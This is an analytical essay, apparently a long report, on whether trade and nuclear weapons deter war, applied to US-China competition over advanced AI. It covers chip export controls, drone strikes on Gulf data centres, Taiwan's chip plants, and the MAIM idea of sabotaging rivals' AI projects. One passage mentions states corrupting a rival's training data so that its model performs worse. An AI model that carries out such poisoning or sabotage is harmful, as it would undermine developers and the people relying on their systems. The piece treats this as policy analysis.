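This is a serious problem for the argument. Connection did raise the cost of war, in line with premise 2, but mostly for countries that had no part in the decision. An importer in Bangladesh, for example, has no say in whether the United States or Israel goes to war. Premise 4 requires the cost to reach the governments that choose war, but a growing share may fall on others as countries become more connected.

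Connections between countries can also prolong a war. In *Why Are Wars Increasingly Difficult to End?* (Rand, Rose and colleagues, 2026), Gideon Rose of the Council on Foreign Relations says wars have become harder to end partly because greater interdependence brings in more outsiders who help the losing side keep fighting. Russia has reportedly shipped military supplies to Iran, according to *Experts warn of worldwide war amid increasingly intertwined conflicts* (Rao, 2026), and North Korean troops are fighting for Russia. Dafna Rand, a former American official, expects the war with Iran to continue as a series of pauses and renewed fighting. If it follows the pattern that Clauset and colleagues found, it will have another chance to escalate with each extra year.

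### The United States and China

The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War. Their goods trade was worth about $580 billion in 2024. Bloomberg Economics estimated that year that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, a tenth of its output. It estimated that the war would reduce China's output by about 17 percent and America's by about 7 percent. Each country also has nuclear weapons that could destroy the other's cities.

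Westad thinks the present resembles the years before 1914. Then as now, the great powers had enjoyed decades of peace, trade was spreading wealth to new countries, and nationalism was growing. He does not think war is inevitable. His first lesson is to end small conflicts before they spread, since few Europeans in June 1914 thought the murder of an archduke mattered outside the Balkans.

The Lowy Institute's *Stop declaring World War III* argues that today's wars resemble the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763 rather than the world wars, whose defining feature was the mobilization of whole societies. In that war, Britain and France fought over colonies and sea power while Prussia fought to survive, and events in one region affected the others without any common cause. On this view, the conflicts in Ukraine, the Gulf and elsewhere influence one another but have not merged. The war with Iran,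 for example, uses up American weapons that Asia may need.

That is a good description of the present, but it doesn't answer Westad. He is concerned with how a limited crisis could become a war between great powers, and the Seven Years' War was such a war. Whether 1914 is a fair comparison for the United States and China depends on what caused the First World War.

If Germany fought because it feared a stronger Russia, the comparison with the United States and China partly holds, because the balance of power between them is also shifting and either could come to believe that a fight over Taiwan would be easier now than later. But Moltke could imagine Germany defeating Russia and France, while neither Washington nor Beijing can expect to win a nuclear war, although both might hope that a war over Taiwan would stay small.

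If Copeland is right that Germany expected to lose its trade, today's situation looks worse than that of 1914. German trade was still growing on the eve of the war, whereas the United States and China have spent years raising tariffs and restricting sales to each other. China eased the pressure in 2025 by suspending its rare earth controls, but either government could tighten restrictions again at short notice.

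If interdependence simply failed to prevent the war, the case gives no reason to expect trade to prevent others, but it isn't evidence about nuclear weapons, which did not yet exist. A few pairs of rivals allow a rough comparison of the effects of trade and nuclear weapons.

| Rivals | Trade between them | Nuclear weapons | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, 1914 | Large | Neither | War |
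| United States and China, 1950 | Small | United States only | War |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1949–1991 | Small | Both | No direct war |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Almost none | Both | Four days of fighting |
| United States and China today | Large | Both | No war |

Across these five pairs, the outcomes match the presence of nuclear weapons more closely than the level of trade. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for four decades while trading very little, so large-scale trade is not necessary for this kind of peace. But five hand-picked pairs are weak evidence, and including a case such as the Chinese–Soviet border fighting of 1969 would make nuclear weapons look less reliable at preventing war.

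Two crises over Taiwan allow a closer test of trade's effect. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the waters near the island, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Trade between China and the United States was worth about $63 billion in 1996. In August 2022, after the speaker of the American House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China fired missiles again, some of them over the island. Trade that year was about $690 billion, eleven times as much. China was no more cautious about displaying force, though its army was also far stronger by then. In both crises China and the United States avoided shooting at each other.

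## What the trend means for competition over advanced AI

If governments rarely attack each other, they will compete over advanced AI mainly by other means. A government can steal what a rival's laboratory has built, or slow the rival down by refusing to sell it chips, breaking into its computers or paying someone to set fire to a substation. All of these carry less risk of war than an invasion. In November 2026, for example, new American restrictions on AI chips took effect on the day the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead.

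This inference depends on governments having a high threshold for violence and on AI not lowering it. The second condition is doubtful because AI could shift power between states quickly and change how they fight.

### Theft first, missiles last

The table ranks six hostile acts against a rival's AI industry from most likely (1) to least likely (6). The ranks are a judgement based on how rivals have behaved in other fields.

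| Act | High threshold for violence | Low threshold for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips or equipment | 1 | 1 |
| Stealing models, designs or research | 2 | 2 |
| Hacking to disrupt work | 3 | 3 |
| Deniable physical sabotage | 4 | 5 |
| Open air or missile strike | 5 | 4 |
| Blockade or invasion | 6 | 6 |

Export controls are the most likely tool because governments already use them openly, and theft is the next most likely because the victim may never notice it. If the threshold for using force is high, sabotage by hired amateurs is more likely than a strike, since the target may be unable to prove who sent them. A government that is readier to use force is more likely to choose a strike, because it has less reason to hide and a missile does more damage than an arsonist.

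The threshold for using force has little effect on which hostile acts are most likely, but it may greatly change the odds of each. Suppose a country loses 1 unit from a theft every second year, an average of 0.5 a year, and would lose 100 units from a strike on its main data centres. If the threshold is high and the yearly chance of a strike is 1 in 1,000, the average yearly loss from strikes is 0.1, less than the loss from theft. If the threshold is low and the chance is 1 in 50, the average yearly loss from strikes is 2, four times the loss from theft.

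AI laboratories are exposed mainly to theft. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would fit on a few portable drives. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. If the threshold for using force is high, a laboratory should spend most of its security budget on vetting people, limiting who can copy the weights and isolating the machines that hold them. If the threshold is low, researchers also need protection from attacks like Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists in their homes in June 2025.

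Data centres also hold the weights, and they are easy to disrupt because they depend on cooling and a large supply of electricity. The best protection against hackers and saboteurs is to separate the control systems from the internet and keep spare transformers. Operators also need several sites far apart to protect against missiles, along with air defences that only a government can provide.

Chip plants take years to replace. In 2018 a computer virus that came in with a new machine stopped production at several plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, though nobody had intended an attack. Since 2024 Ukraine has struck a chip plant in Bryansk, Russia, that supplies weapons makers. Russia's nuclear weapons did not prevent these strikes once the two countries were at war.

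Protection against theft can conflict with protection against strikes. A laboratory that fears missiles should keep copies of its model in several places, but if each site has a 2 percent chance of losing its copy to a thief in a given year, the chance of at least one theft across three sites is about 6 percent. To decide how many copies to keep, the laboratory needs a rough idea of how high the threshold for a strike is.

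### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In the first days of March 2026, drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged one in Bahrain, according to company statements (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli attack. Amazon said the strikes had damaged buildings and power supplies, and that water from firefighting had caused further damage (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). In April a second group of sites in Bahrain failed, which took all of Amazon's cloud services there offline.

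On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three "availability zones" in the Emirates. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Cloud companies divide each region into zones with separate buildings and power, so that a fire or power cut in one does not affect the others. If three zones each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a year, all three would fail in the same year about once in a million years, but a war threatens all of them at once. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain had gone beyond what its design could withstand.

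Air defence offers limited protection. If defenders stop nine in ten drones, as they did in the Gulf, an attacker that sends 20 at one data centre has an 88 percent chance of hitting it at least once.

*AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this would work for the largest AI projects. They estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also argue that it would not stop hackers or disloyal staff.

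Iran may have come to see data centres as valuable targets, though it does not seem to have attacked in order to slow American AI. In July its Revolutionary Guards said they had fired cruise missiles at Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Since Amazon's services there had gone offline in April, the announcement is better evidence of Iran's intentions than of further damage. Wu and Dong expect more such attacks, because disabling data centres and cloud platforms can interrupt an enemy's communications, command and supplies at once.

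These strikes are consistent with the ranking for a high threshold, because the war had begun for other reasons. But they show that a data centre's safety depends on the conflicts of both the country it stands in and the country that owns it. A company that builds in the Gulf for cheap energy is also exposed to the region's risk of war.

### Cutting off the chips

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get around the ban by renting computing power from data centres abroad. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese firms with computing power from Southeast Asian data centres. American authorities are investigating the company on suspicion of diverting advanced chips to China.

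Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule that requires suppliers of advanced chips to obtain a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

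"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of these chips. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule should catch any large training project without affecting small customers.

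The rule also removed an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The Trump administration had already announced that it would not enforce the regulation containing that category. American policy now relies mainly on controlling hardware, so preventing foreign access to model weights is largely up to the companies that own them.

Export controls substitute for force in that they let a government hold back a rival without killing anyone. They may still make war more likely because, as with unconditional sanctions, a country that cannot get the chips whatever it does gains nothing by behaving well. The United States has licensed sales of the H200 chip to China, which leaves China something to lose. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's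 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Controls can also convince a country that its position will only get worse, as the American oil embargo convinced Japan in 1941. The comparison is loose, because Japan's fleet would have run out of fuel within about two years, while China's armed forces do not depend on the newest AI chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, but they are making progress, and a country that expects to catch up has a reason to wait. The danger would increase if Chinese leaders concluded that AI would soon decide the balance of power and that China could not catch up in time.

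American officials seem aware of the risk of provoking China. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on chip sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to Tang. The two governments are also discussing lower tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's less sensitive goods, so trade in consumer goods and farm products may survive while trade in advanced technology shrinks.

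### Taiwan's plants as restraint and prize

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, nearly all of them in Taiwan. Some people call the island's chip industry its "silicon shield", because a war would probably close plants that China and the United States both need. This is premise 2 applied to a single industry.

American export controls make Taiwan's chip plants less of a deterrent to China, because China loses less when the plants stop if it cannot buy their best chips. As in the earlier bargaining example, war is more likely when only one side depends on a trade than when both do, and the side that doesn't depend on it can demand more. If the United States needs Taiwan's advanced chips and China has learned to do without them, China is in the stronger position. But China still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, and a war would harm it much more than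 the loss of chips alone.

Seizing Taiwan's chip plants would probably bring China little, because they need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate. Brooks's argument that conquerors cannot capture a supply chain applies especially well to these plants.

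China might instead gain from depriving the United States of Taiwan's chips. A blockade that stopped shipments for two years would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones that already manage without the best chips. If China were losing a race over AI, it would therefore have a reason to act against Taiwan even if every plant were destroyed. The harm to American companies would build slowly, because data centres would keep the chips they already have.

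In 2021 the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to disable TSMC's factories if China invaded. The threat could deter a government that wants to use the factories, but not one that wants to deny them to the United States.

China has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and TSMC was founded in 1987, so chips are also not the reason for the dispute. Chinese leaders who care mainly about national unity would see the loss of the plants as a drawback, perhaps a small one compared with gaining Taiwan.

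The United States can reduce its exposure to the risks in Taiwan by making more chips at home, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. TSMC already produces advanced chips in Arizona. Domestic production makes sense for American supply, but less dependence would mean less restraint on war, as in the model by Mayer and colleagues. Beijing might also conclude that Washington had less reason to defend the island.

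### Attacking a rival's AI before it is finished

AI could create an extreme form of the commitment problem. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, ten years of progress would take one year. They think the first state to achieve this might find ways to track submarines, locate mobile missile launchers or shoot down incoming warheads. Its rivals could then no longer rely on being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and no promise of restraint would reassure them.

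Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) conclude that rivals would sabotage any such project before it succeeded. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect states to begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data to make a model perform worse than expected. States would then move to open cyberattacks on power or cooling supplies, and finally to missile strikes on data centres, though the three think strikes would probably be unnecessary. They argue that no state would dare to try for dominance because each could expect this response.

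Rivals would also be motivated by the fear that a state might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. This fear is easier to calm than fear of domination, because the state running the project also wants to avoid an accident and has less reason to resist inspection.

Whether an attack makes sense depends on how bad a rival's success would be and how likely the attack is to lead to nuclear war. The table sets the harm from nuclear war at 1,000, so a government should attack only if the harm the attack prevents is greater than 1,000 times the added chance of nuclear war.

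| Harm from the rival's success | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war if the attack ends the project | Highest acceptable risk if it prevents only a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 30% | 3% |
| 900 | 90% | 9% |

Much of the dispute over preventive attack is about which row of the table leaders will think describes their situation. If they see AI as another important industry, even a small risk of nuclear war is too high. If they believe a rival's AI would leave their country helpless, they might accept a large risk. The last column matters because sabotage usually delays a project without ending it, since developers can restore a model from a copy and train again.

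Governments have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme and later cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The United States never bombed the Soviet programme, and in the early 1960s it seriously considered attacking China's but decided against it. China tested its first bomb in 1964. States have sabotaged weaker countries' programmes and sometimes bombed them, but they have not bombed those of great powers. This record supports the prediction of sabotage more than that of missile strikes.

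Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected to the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an obvious attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack in response to research, which is gradual and mostly secret. AI has no clear equivalent of a nuclear test, and each model is a little better than the one before, so a government that judged each step separately might never find the right moment to strike.

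Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage would probably not work, because states would struggle to see what their rivals were doing and could not be sure sabotage would succeed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise argues that stability depends on both sides having enough visibility and ability to sabotage. If only one side has both, the other can neither deter nor reassure its rival.

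*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, which it treats as a promising alternative to a race. But it warns that better surveillance and cyber defence could make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which it calls dangerously unstable. This would remove the middle options in the ranking above and leave governments to choose between export controls and missiles.

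As remedies, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on how they would respond to each kind of act, let rivals inspect data centres, and build them far from cities. They also want an understanding, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, that nobody will fortify data centres. But a remote data centre is a more tempting target, because an attacker can destroy it without killing many civilians. Leaving data centres unprotected also exposes them to attackers who have no interest in deterring a race. Drones hit data centres in the Emirates, for example, even though the Emirates were not seeking world dominance.

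*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (RAND, 2025) examines the wider question. Another RAND paper from that year, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, looks specifically at preventive attack. Such an attack is unlikely partly because four conditions must hold at once. Leaders must expect the rival to succeed soon, believe that its success would be disastrous, think that an attack would stop it, and judge the risk of retaliation acceptable. If each condition had a 30 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be less than 1 percent.

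But the four conditions are not independent. A sudden breakthrough could convince leaders within weeks that the rival was close and its success would be disastrous, and fear might then make them more optimistic about an attack. If one shock made each condition 80 percent likely, the chance of all four would be 41 percent. The low estimate is reasonable for ordinary years but understates the risk in a crisis, so governments would do better to agree on inspections and warnings before a breakthrough than after one.

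### Speed, knowledge and losses

AI also changes how states fight, which could affect the threshold even if no country gains a decisive lead. Wu and Dong argue that AI leaves governments less time to manage a crisis by checking information, correcting mistakes and making small concessions. They say the American military used its Maven system, which analyses data to find targets, to hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, ten times as efficiently as before.

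The Iran war is a weak example of diplomacy having too little time, since the United States and Israel chose when to attack and did so during negotiations. Fast targeting is more dangerous if it gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. In Powell's model, if war destroys a tenth of the prize and striking first adds 5 percentage points to a state's chance of winning, both sides prefer peace. If it adds 10 points, each side prefers to attack. Two governments that each expect to lose 1,000 targets on the first day could reach that point without either wanting war.

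Better intelligence could have the opposite effect. In the earlier bargaining example, A knew only that B's cost of fighting lay somewhere between 0 and 0.4, and the chance of war was 25 percent. If AI helped A narrow this range to between 0.1 and 0.3, A would make the same demand of 0.6, but B would always accept it, and the chance of war would fall to zero.

Militaries will also use AI to hide and deceive. Burdette et al. (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advise the American military to use AI for mass and deception, among other things. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "fog of war machine" that produces elaborate false signals. A government can also hide how capable its best AI is more easily than it can hide a fleet. If Lebow is right that leaders who miscalculated usually ignored information they already had, more information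 will help less than it does in the model.

Autonomous weapons reduce the user's losses more than remotely piloted drones do, because they need fewer operators and keep working when the enemy jams communications. As with drones, war becomes more likely if only one side's losses fall, but may not if both sides' losses fall equally. The United States and China are both building autonomous weapons, so the added danger is probably greatest for smaller countries that have none.

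### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about some of these dangers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always stays under human control. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

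The next day Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In his words, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no agreement about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

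The promise builds on one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new wording covers more but is easier to satisfy. A president who orders a bombing campaign is a human involved in launching it, even if software picks every target. A military that hits 1,000 targets in a day hits one every 86 seconds on average. One officer approving them all would have little time to check anything, and ten officers sharing the work would have about 14 minutes per target.

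Neither government can easily verify that the other keeps such a promise, because a weapon with a human operator may look the same as one without. Both leaders give up little by making it, since neither is likely to want a machine to start a war. The promise does not cover preventive attack, which a human would order.

The safety channel could be more useful. If a training run fails or a data centre catches fire, each government will wonder whether the other was responsible, and a quick, credible denial could prevent retaliation for an accident. The channel will help only if officials use it in a crisis and believe what they hear, which they may not do after years of covert operations on both sides.

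Taiwan remains the most likely cause of a direct war between the United States and China. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship, and Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Their tariff truce was still unsettled, and they planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
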